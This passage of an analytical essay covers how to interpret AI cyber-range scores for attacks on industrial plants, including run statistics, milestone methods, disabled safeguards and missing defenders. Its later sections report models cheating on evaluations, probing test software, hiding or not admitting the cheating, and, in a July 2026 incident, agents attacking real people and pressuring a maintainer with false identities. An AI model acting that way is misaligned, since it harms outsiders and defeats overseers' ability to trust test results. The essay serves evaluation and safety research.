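The second interval may not apply to the early checkpoint that failed on Cooling Tower, because AISI's April post reports ten attempts for The Last Ones but gives no number for the industrial range. Zero completions in five attempts would be compatible with any true completion rate up to 52%, and zero in three with any up to 71%. Even with ten attempts, the early checkpoint's interval would overlap with the newer checkpoint's between 7% and 31%.

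Only runs that reach the OT steps provide evidence of OT ability. The newer checkpoint's seven failures could all have happened before those steps, which would make its OT record three out of three (interval 29% to 100%), or all at those steps, which would make it 3 in 10 (interval 7% to 65%). The completion rate is therefore compatible with almost any level of OT skill. Failures at the OT steps are also weak evidence when few runs get that far. If two runs reach the controllers and both stop there, the true success rate at OT could still be as high as 84%.

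More runs would help, but few of them would reach the controllers. On the invented range, 6.25% of runs reach the OT steps, so a tester would need about 160 runs to expect ten to get that far. At $425 each, roughly what a full run with Mythos Preview might cost, the total would be $68,000.

### Why a model might stop at the OT steps

Suppose a model gets through the IT steps every time but always stops at the controllers. It may lack OT skill, but at least five other causes would produce the same score.

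| Possible cause | What the record of the run would contain | Test that would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing process knowledge | Successful changes to the wrong values, or by the wrong amount | Supply the engineering drawings |
| Unsuitable tools | Badly formed messages that the controller rejects or ignores | Supply software for the plant's protocols |
| Faulty simulation | Correct commands with no effect | Run a prepared solution |
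| Refusal | A statement that the model will not continue | Repeat the run with safeguards switched off |
| Caution | Only readings and no changes, or an early end with tokens left | State clearly that the equipment is a test system and that the model may change it |
| Exhausted budget | Progress that continues until the limit | Raise the limit |

Refusals are easy to find in a log, but a score may not distinguish them from other failures. Zhou and colleagues discarded and repeated runs that failed because of the equipment, but counted explicit refusals as ordinary failures. Counting refusals this way is reasonable for estimating what a customer could get a model to do, but less suitable for estimating the model's ability, since an attacker might find a way around the refusal.

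How a run ends can help rule out some causes of a halt. In the process with four connected tanks, 22 runs changed a relevant value but did not achieve the goal, and all 22 continued until they ran out of actions or time. In the heating and mixing processes, 26 runs kept the process abnormal for five seconds but did not achieve the final goal, and 20 of them also ended at one of these limits. A model that had refused or given up would usually have ended the run sooner. Caution is harder to exclude, because a cautious model can use all its actions or time taking harmless readings.

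A run that reaches the action limit might still have failed with a larger budget. Successes that are still accumulating near the limit are better evidence that more actions would help. GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 28 runs by the 50th action and in 38 by the 100th, the maximum. Gemini 3.5 Flash had at most 7 successes at the halfway point and finished with 15. Both would probably have scored higher with more actions.

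A simulation's scoring can also be faulty. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), a review of AI agents working on websites, looks for runs that were scored as failures even though they met every requirement at some point. If the completed state lasted and the agent gave the required final answer, the scoring program was wrong. Otherwise, the agent made a mistake after doing the hard part of the task. In an industrial range, a model might open the right breaker and then close it again while checking its work. That run would be a failure, but it wouldn't be good evidence that the model is weak at OT.

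Some causes of a halt matter more than others for estimating risk. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends that testers first make a basic effort to get good performance out of a model, then sort the remaining failures by how easily more effort would fix them. A missing protocol library is easy to fix, because an attacker could install one in minutes. A failure to work out how four connected tanks affect one another is more likely to reflect a real limit in the model's ability.

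### Starting runs at the OT boundary

The most direct way to measure OT ability is to skip the IT steps. At the water utility, testers could give the model control of the engineers' workstation and ask it to make the tank overflow. Ten runs would then provide ten observations at the OT steps, whereas the invented range needed about 160 runs to provide that many.

The difficulty is choosing a fair starting point. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) studied a general version of this design called the milestone method. Testers divide a task into milestones, start the model at each one as if it had passed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates to estimate how often it would complete the whole task. The study compared these estimates with the results of complete runs on ten tasks, with 100 runs per task and 100 per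 milestone.

The method worked well when a complete run counted as a success only if the model passed every milestone in order, with the true rate falling outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for only one task. When only the final answer mattered, as it usually does in practice, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it. The models had reached correct answers by routes the milestones left out. A range with one planted route should have less of this problem, but an attacker in a real plant might skip several of the designer's steps by using a contractor's maintenance connection.

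A prepared start can also differ from the position a model would reach by itself. The OT steps would look too easy if testers supplied a list of passwords that the model would never have compiled, and too hard if they left out an engineering document that it would have read on the way. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that tests from prepared states don't check whether the two positions are equivalent.

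Højmark and colleagues used starting points that the models had reached in their own runs, instead of ones written by humans. On a range made of virtual machines, testers could do the same by saving a copy of the machines and the model's notes whenever a run reaches the plant's network. They could then restart some runs from that copy with only the remaining tokens and others with a full budget. If only the runs with a full budget succeeded, the model could do the OT steps, but the IT steps had left it too few tokens.

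Testers also have to decide how much progress the attacker loses after a failed attempt. Suppose an attack has four steps, each try at a step has a 5% chance of success, and the attacker makes 40 tries in total. The chance of finishing is about 0.02% if every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, and about 14% if the attacker keeps all progress.

How reassuring a record of failures is also depends on whether a failed try erases the attacker's progress. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a test in which two early Gemini models failed all ten tries at each of four steps. They calculated how many tries an attacker could make in a real campaign while the chance of completion stayed at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The result was at least 169 tries if failures erase all progress, but only 10 if the attacker keeps all of it. An intruder who can stay on the engineers'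 workstation while trying one command after another keeps nearly all their progress, while one whom the staff throw out after the first crash loses most of it. Failed OT tests are therefore more reassuring for a plant with good monitoring.

### Changing one condition at a time

Once runs start at the same point, testers can change a single condition and see which steps become easier. Keppler and colleagues changed the tools. With ready-made protocol functions, GPT-5.1 succeeded at almost every task on the live device, so nearly all of its earlier failures were due to unsuitable tools. The same functions raised the score of GPT-5 nano, the smallest model, only from 40% to 57%. Most of its failures must have had another cause, likely a poor understanding of the device's data, since models in the study often tried to change read-only values.

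Zhou and colleagues supplied more detailed process readings in 90 runs, and these helped only at the later stages. The models read data from the PLC in all 90 matching runs without the extra readings, so the improvement came after they had learned to communicate with it. This suggests that they had lacked information about the process.

Replacing the real PLCs with a software PLC raised overall success from 31% to 50%. But among runs that changed a relevant value, success rates were similar, at 55% on the real PLCs and 50% on the software one, so the physical part was about as hard as before.

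Changing the physical process while keeping the same PLC tests the physical part of the attack. On the two PLCs that models could read in nearly every run, the four models other than GPT-5.5 sustained the harmful condition in 15 of 24 runs with a single tank and 3 of 24 with four connected tanks. The models and PLCs were the same, so the process must account for most of the difference.

Runs also failed in different ways depending on the process. In the four-tank process, 14 of the 33 runs that changed a relevant value never made the process abnormal for five seconds. In the heating and mixing processes, 65 of 70 such runs made the process abnormal for at least that long, but 26 of those 65 could not sustain the harmful condition against the PLC's own program.

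Giving the model hints between actions, as Ghanem described, can help identify why it stopped with less work. At the water utility, one hint might identify the memory value that holds the upper set point, and another the settings for connecting to the PLC. If the model finishes when given the first hint but not when given the second, it probably lacked process knowledge. If the second hint is enough, the problem was connecting to the PLC.

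Testers would do better to report which hints a model needed and where than to convert this help into an estimate of how often the model would succeed alone. Højmark and colleagues tested one method of making such an estimate, and it severely underestimated success in their experiments. In this method, an expert picks an action from a ranked list of the model's proposals. If the expert picks the proposal in position *i*, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). Even choosing the first proposal halves the estimate, so a model that needed no help in any of ten steps would get an estimate of about 0.1% (0.5^10).

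### Comparing models with people and reading the logs

Human attempts can show whether the model stopped because of a fault in the range or because of its own limits. For the OT steps, testers could give the same starting point and tools to a control engineer with little hacking experience and to a security tester who has never worked in a plant. If both fail, the range may be faulty or very hard. If only the engineer succeeds, the model probably lacks process knowledge. If both finish within an hour, the model may have a more general problem, such as losing track of a long plan.

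Logs take less effort to use, because every run already produces one. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026), a study of partial progress in CTFs, takes a series of milestones from each task's published solution. An automated evaluator then reads the log and marks each milestone as passed or failed. This works because every task in the study has a single solution path. It would work less well on a network without a planted path, such as Zero Energy.

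Reviewers should not rely on the model's own account of what it achieved. Zhou and colleagues scored runs from recorded network traffic and an independent history of the process, and ignored the model's claims. The model's notes are still useful for finding the cause of a failure. They might show that a model wanted to raise the tank's upper set point but chose the wrong number, or that it never realised there was a set point. Drawings would help the first model, but the second might not know what to look for in them.

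### Whether weak OT skills would protect a plant

If careful tests find that models are good at IT attacks but poor at OT attacks, plant owners might reasonably take some comfort. Few criminals know how to make a particular process fail in a particular way, and a model that lacks this knowledge can't supply it. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that modelling an industrial process with machine learning would help advanced attackers fail less often but would not improve the operations of less skilled ones. If that is also true of general-purpose models, less skilled attackers, who are the larger group, would gain little ability to cause precise physical damage.

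Zhou and colleagues are less optimistic, concluding that unfamiliar protocols and missing documents slow an attack but are not lasting protection. Their models had to work out the protocol and the PLC's values for themselves, and at least one run still succeeded in each of the 16 combinations of PLC and process. No operator intervened in the tests, so the result is weaker evidence about a staffed plant, but it does show that models can learn some of the missing knowledge during an attack.

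Human help is a bigger problem for the optimistic view. Suppose a model gets through the IT steps 90% of the time and the OT steps 5% of the time. Alone, it completes 4.5% of its attacks. If an experienced engineer takes over at the boundary and succeeds 80% of the time, the rate rises to 72%. A state-backed group may already employ such engineers, in which case the model's weakness at OT would hardly matter. It would still be a real obstacle for a lone criminal, who would have to find an engineer willing to help.

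Many attackers also don't need precise control. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 used the operators' own screens, and ransomware in an office network doesn't have to send commands to a PLC. A range may require a specific final state, such as a pump running at the wrong speed, but an extortionist might accept any interruption that the owner would pay to end. Poor OT skill can itself cause damage, as it did to the PLC in Forescout's experiment.

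A model's weak OT skills would therefore mainly protect plants from people who have no industrial experience and want a specific physical effect. That would stop many possible attackers from causing some of the worst outcomes, such as an overflow hidden behind a normal reading, but it would do much less to prevent outages. The protection might also be short-lived compared with a physical safeguard such as a key switch on a PLC. AISI reported that Mythos Preview had failed on Cooling Tower, and only a month later reported that a newer checkpoint had completed it.

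## What a range score leaves out

Even if testers know exactly where and why a model stopped, they know only how it did on their own network. A plant owner needs to know how often an attack on a real plant would succeed. That rate may be lower than the success rate on the range, because real networks contain obstacles that the range lacks, or higher, because real attackers have help that the model didn't get in the test.

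*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a completed task proves a model can do at least that much, but that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another. Mythos Preview's completions of Cooling Tower therefore set a minimum for what that checkpoint can do on an undefended network with the same budget. Its success rate against a plant with security staff could be much lower.

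### Free access and missing defenders

In AISI's first two ranges, the model started with network access, so the completion rate overestimates how often a whole attack would succeed. For example, if intruders get into one in five of the utilities they target and a model completes 30% of the attacks from there, 6% of all attempts succeed. The overestimate disappears if the attacker already has a way in, such as a contractor's stolen password.

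These ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. This also makes the score too high, by an amount that depends on how many of the model's actions could raise an alarm. Suppose a model takes 20 such actions, and each has a 5% chance of leading staff to shut the intruder out. The model would get through all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95^20), so a 30% completion rate on the range would fall to about 11%. With 100 such actions, the model would avoid being shut out less than 1% of the time.

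The real reduction could be smaller. The test doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms, and the model might attack more carefully if its instructions told it to. An alarm also helps only if somebody responds in time, and a small utility may have nobody watching at night. For a plant like that, leaving defenders out of the test does little to make the score less accurate.

### Simple scaffolds, limited tokens and no human help

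Other test conditions make scores too low. On its short tasks, AISI uses a simple scaffold and a small token budget to keep models comparable. Without a token limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task they can handle. Attackers don't need comparable results and can use as many tokens as they can afford. On the ranges, where the budget is much larger, some models were still making progress when they ran out of tokens.

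A model on a range also works alone. In a real attack it could have human help, either from the attacker, as in Monterrey, or from a control engineer at the steps where models are weakest.

No single correction can account for all these conditions, because their effects depend on the attacker and the target. A range score is probably too low for a skilled group attacking an unmonitored plant and too high for an unsupervised agent attacking a well-monitored one.

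### AgentCyberRange: defenders, decoys and hints

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested several of the conditions that AISI's first ranges left out. The researchers, from Fudan University in China, built two sets of tasks. In the first, a model receives the address of a web application and has to find and exploit its flaws. The set has 15 real applications with 110 flaws in total. In the second, the model starts from an entry point to one of eight simulated company networks and tries to take over as many machines as it can. The networks have 156 machines in total, including 113 decoys. The networks imitate companies rather than industrial plants, so the results are evidence about IT skills only.

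Some of the networks have antivirus software or honeypots (fake services meant to catch intruders). In some, an AI agent defends the network and reacts to noisy scans or repeated failed logins. A program checks each claimed success against evidence from the target, so a model gets no credit for an unsupported claim.

| Model | Web flaws exploited, average of three runs | Network targets taken over, average of three runs | Network targets taken over at least once in three runs |
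|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

The web result gives some idea of how hard the break-in is. An attacker may need only one flaw, so even a rate of 16% could be enough. Over three runs, GPT-5.5 exploited 31 different flaws across 12 of the 15 applications. Not every flaw gives control of a server, and the researchers chose applications they knew were vulnerable. Even so, a model can sometimes complete the step that AISI skipped.

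When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, models could alter the file and quickly regain their foothold. But they repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs, which might have exposed them in a real company. This is direct evidence that the models made enough noise for the lack of defenders to matter. Testers could measure how much it matters by running the same network with its defences on and off.

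Liu and colleagues also repeated the tasks with hints, such as a map of the network or the type of flaw to look for. GPT-5.5's rate rose to 33.0% on the web applications, about double its rate without hints, and to 46.3% on the networks, about one and a half times its rate without hints. An insider or an experienced colleague could supply similar information, so human help can make a large difference.

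These scores may also be too low because each run had a two-hour limit. The network runs averaged 81 to 111 minutes, depending on the model, so the limit probably cut some short. The median successful runs on Zero Energy lasted many hours.

### Why one plant can't represent all of them

The eight company networks also varied widely in difficulty, even though the same team designed them all on the same principles. The best models took over nearly everything on some networks and made no progress beyond the entry point on others. If the team had built only one network, its conclusion about a model would have depended heavily on which one it built.

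Industrial plants probably differ more than these networks do. A waterworks, a refinery and a substation use different equipment, protocols and safety systems, and their processes respond differently to commands. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, changing the PLC or the process turned most successes into failures for some models. Cooling Tower simulates one industrial control system, so it can't include this variety.

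More attempts on the same range don't show how a model would perform at other plants. Suppose a model always succeeds at half of all plants and never at the other half. A thousand attempts on one simulated plant would give a completion rate of 0% or 100%, although the true rate across plants is 50%. One attempt at each of ten different plants would give a much better estimate. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* makes the related point that testers can make statistical predictions about other tasks drawn from the same set. Testers with only one plant have no such set.

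A range score may be too high or too low for real plants, depending on how the simulated plant compares with them, which is hard to know. Attackers whose model works well with one manufacturer's controllers can also look for plants that use them, so their success rate could be well above the average for all plants. Completing the range is still evidence that a model has skills needed to attack many plants, such as finding the machine that engineers use to program the controllers.

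### What disabled safeguards measure

AISI runs many of its tests of closed models with the developers' safeguards switched off. Anthropic describes this as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. The main safeguards are classifiers, separate filters that block requests or answers that look like part of an attack. If a tester left them on and the model failed, it could be hard to tell whether the model lacked the skill or a filter had stopped it.

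Refusals cause the same problem. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 of its trials on the company networks, and Liu and colleagues left those trials out of its score.

A score from a model tested without safeguards measures the model's capability. It overestimates what a member of the public can get from the same model. It is a better guide to what someone with a stolen copy, or an approved customer with fewer restrictions, could do.

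Estimating what the public can get from a model requires a second test, in which the safeguards are on and people try to get around them. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests, and said it worked against the best-defended systems. Safeguards therefore make misuse harder but don't rule it out. Comparing the results of the two tests over time would show how much protection the safeguards add and whether that protection shrinks as people find new ways around them.

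### Capability is one part of risk

Even a perfect estimate of success would not be an estimate of risk. A simple model of the harm to expect from attacks in a year has three factors:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × average damage per success

A range score is evidence only about the second factor. The first depends on who wants to attack plants, what they can gain and whether they can get a suitable model. The third depends on the plant. For example, the 2015 outages in Ukraine would probably have lasted longer if the companies had been unable to operate their equipment by hand.

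The number of attempts and the success rate can also move in opposite directions. If expert groups make 100 attempts a year and succeed in 2% of them, two attacks succeed. If a cheap model then attracts less skilled attackers, who add 1,000 attempts and succeed in 1% of them, the total rises to twelve, even though the average attacker is less capable. A mediocre score for a cheap model that anyone can download may therefore matter more than a high score for a model that few people can use.

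According to Epoch AI, some critics of the alarm over Mythos Preview pointed out that the release of GPT-5.5, which they considered about as capable, did not lead to a catastrophe. This is some evidence about short-term risk but weak evidence about capability, because safeguards, a lack of interested attackers or the time needed to prepare an attack could explain why nothing happened.

Defenders use the same capability to find flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious software flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. Higher spending on finding flaws may explain much of the rise. Finding a flaw reduces the risk only once owners install the fix, and installation is often slow in industrial plants.

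### Models that break the rules of a test

A range score can also misrepresent what happened in the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is forbidden by the rules or outside the scope of the task. All five models it examined cheated in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4.

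The models tried to cheat by searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines outside the task, or probing the test software for the answer. The cheating rates count all attempts, successful or not, and are minimum figures because the automated monitor that read the logs may have missed some. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often. It thinks the way a developer trains a model substantially influences how often it cheats.

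Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 runs legitimately, and in ten of the other 70 it finds the answer in the test software. Its recorded score would be 40% instead of 30%, a third too high. On an industrial range, a model might change the number that the scoring program reads without changing the simulated water level, and the program would then record an overflow that didn't happen in the simulation.

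Cheating attempts are common enough to affect small tests. If a model attempts to cheat in 7.8% of runs, the chance that at least one of ten runs includes an attempt is 56%. If it attempts to cheat in 14.1% of runs, the chance is 78%. Both rates come from CTFs and may be higher or lower on a range, where runs are longer and the model has more to explore.

Some actions that a test forbids would also work in a real attack. A tester may rule out attacking the server that hosts the range, but a criminal could attack the server that hosts a utility's machines. Excluding every run in which the model attacks the host could therefore make the score too low. Searching for a published solution to the range would not help in a real attack, because no one has published one for the target plant. Testers need to know what the model did before they can decide how to count the run.

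Reviewers cannot rely on a model to report its own cheating. According to AISI, models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning is also incomplete. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of cheating in 40% of its cases. Reviewers therefore have to read the action log, which records what the model did even when it gave no explanation.

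Logs can also reveal testers' mistakes. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that a success rate doesn't show how a model solved a task, and that a test uses many pieces of software, any of which can have bugs. In one case from the cheating study, a mistake had made a task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. It did no damage, but a log that recorded only "failed" would have hidden both the faulty task and the attempted break-in.

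AISI says it reviews logs by hand for all its published capability results and knows of no case where cheating it missed inflated them. This makes the three Cooling Tower completions more credible, although manual review can't rule out cheating that nobody noticed. Review also takes time and can come too late to make a test's results usable. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

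### The incident of July 2026

A week after AISI published the cheating study, its security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system. AISI had been comparing an existing cyber range with a new one in 122 runs with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions that AI agents took against real people and organisations on the internet during ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

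In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

The agents did not break out of the test environment. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so they could download tools, and the developers' cyber filters were off. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear impossible to finish without going beyond its scope. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with correct instructions.

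Anthropic has disclosed four incidents of its own in tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given Claude access.

The incident also affects how to interpret repeated runs. One agent left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents in the same test found and used them. The usual calculation of how much ten attempts can show assumes that the runs are independent, and these were not. If one run can help the next, ten successes might mostly reflect one discovery that the other nine runs reused.

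AISI and Anthropic published follow-up studies in October. AISI restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its earlier actions, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the model attacked just as often as before, and it often justified this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. Anthropic replayed the run from a point before the attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

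These studies are relevant to a common concern about ranges, that a model may act differently because it knows it is being tested. It might attack more freely because it thinks nobody will be hurt, which would make the score too high, or hold back to appear less dangerous, which would make the score too low. Evidence that the target was real did not change Mythos 5's attack rate. That result comes from one model in one situation with its safeguards off, so it doesn't establish how other models would behave in a real plant.

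AISI staff must now justify giving a model internet access, which used to be routine on the institute's cyber ranges. AISI is also adding finer controls on what each range can contact, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and extra checks that the intended solution works. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that future evaluations will have no internet access at all, which goes further than AISI's own statement. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that AISI has scanned about 40,000 logs of earlier runs for similar behaviour.

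The new restrictions protect outsiders, but without the internet a model can't download a missing tool or look up a controller's manual, as a real attacker could. Its score may therefore be lower than that of an equally capable model tested before July. Testers could reduce the difference by supplying common tools and manuals inside the range.

### Private ranges and open ones

AISI has good reason to keep much of its test material private. A model that has seen a published solution in training, or can find one online, could score highly without having the skill being tested. Publishing the material would also give attackers worked examples.

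Outsiders can't repeat the test, so they have to trust AISI's configuration of the network, its count of completed steps and its review of the logs. AISI itself found and disclosed the router error in Zero Energy, which suggests it is honest, but an outside team with a copy of the range might have found the error before the models did. AISI also depends on voluntary agreements with developers for access to their unreleased models.

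Liu and colleagues, by contrast, released the networks, tasks and testing software for AgentCyberRange. Other laboratories can run the same model, change the budget or the scaffold, and look for faults in the scoring. This is particularly useful because results varied so much between runs. In one run, GPT-5.5 failed to break into a service using a ready-made tool, and in another it wrote its own tool and succeeded.

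But the open ranges will probably become less informative over time, as solutions spread and owners fix the flaws that were unknown when the researchers chose them. High scores from future models will be hard to interpret unless testers change details of the ranges so that memorised solutions fail. Testing on both open and private ranges could help, because if a model did much better on the open ranges than on private ones of similar difficulty, contamination would be a likely cause. AISI could also publish each range after it stops using it, so that others can check its old results.

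### When an imperfect range can measure change

Supporters of ranges can reply that a score can be useful without predicting real attacks. If every model faces the same network with the same budget and no defenders, the same omissions apply to all of them, and a better score is still a sign of a more capable model.

This argument is good when the conditions are the same and there are enough attempts to rule out luck. It supports AISI's comparison of the two Mythos Preview checkpoints better than any claim about how often either would succeed against a real plant. Combining several tests, as Epoch AI did in its index, makes the argument stronger because the tests are unlikely to share all the same faults.

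A range that omits a real-world condition can rank models in the wrong order if that condition affects some models more than others. Suppose model A completes 60% of its runs on an undefended range but takes 20 noisy actions per run, meaning actions that defenders could detect, while model B completes 40% and takes five. If each noisy action has a 5% chance of ending the attack, A's completion rate falls to about 22% and B's to 31%. The undefended range would rank A first, but B would be more dangerous to a plant with defenders.

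Test conditions can also affect the size of a change in score, even if they don't affect its direction. Newer models make better use of large token budgets, so a range test with a small budget might show which model is better but greatly underestimate its lead.

A range also can't measure change when every model scores close to zero or close to 100%. Scores were near the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, which helped to hide the gap between the two models, according to Epoch AI. AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to separate the strongest models or track trends. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a Stanford University warning that tests meant to last for years are reaching their limits "in months", and reports that Irregular and other organisations have been building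 harder ones.

Replacing or hardening a range lets testers distinguish between models again, but the new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. If a model completes 60% of runs on the old network and its successor completes 20% on a new one with defenders, nobody can tell from those figures which model is better. Testers can link the two sets of scores by also running some older models on the new range, if developers still make them available. They need to do this while the old range is still hard enough to distinguish between those models.
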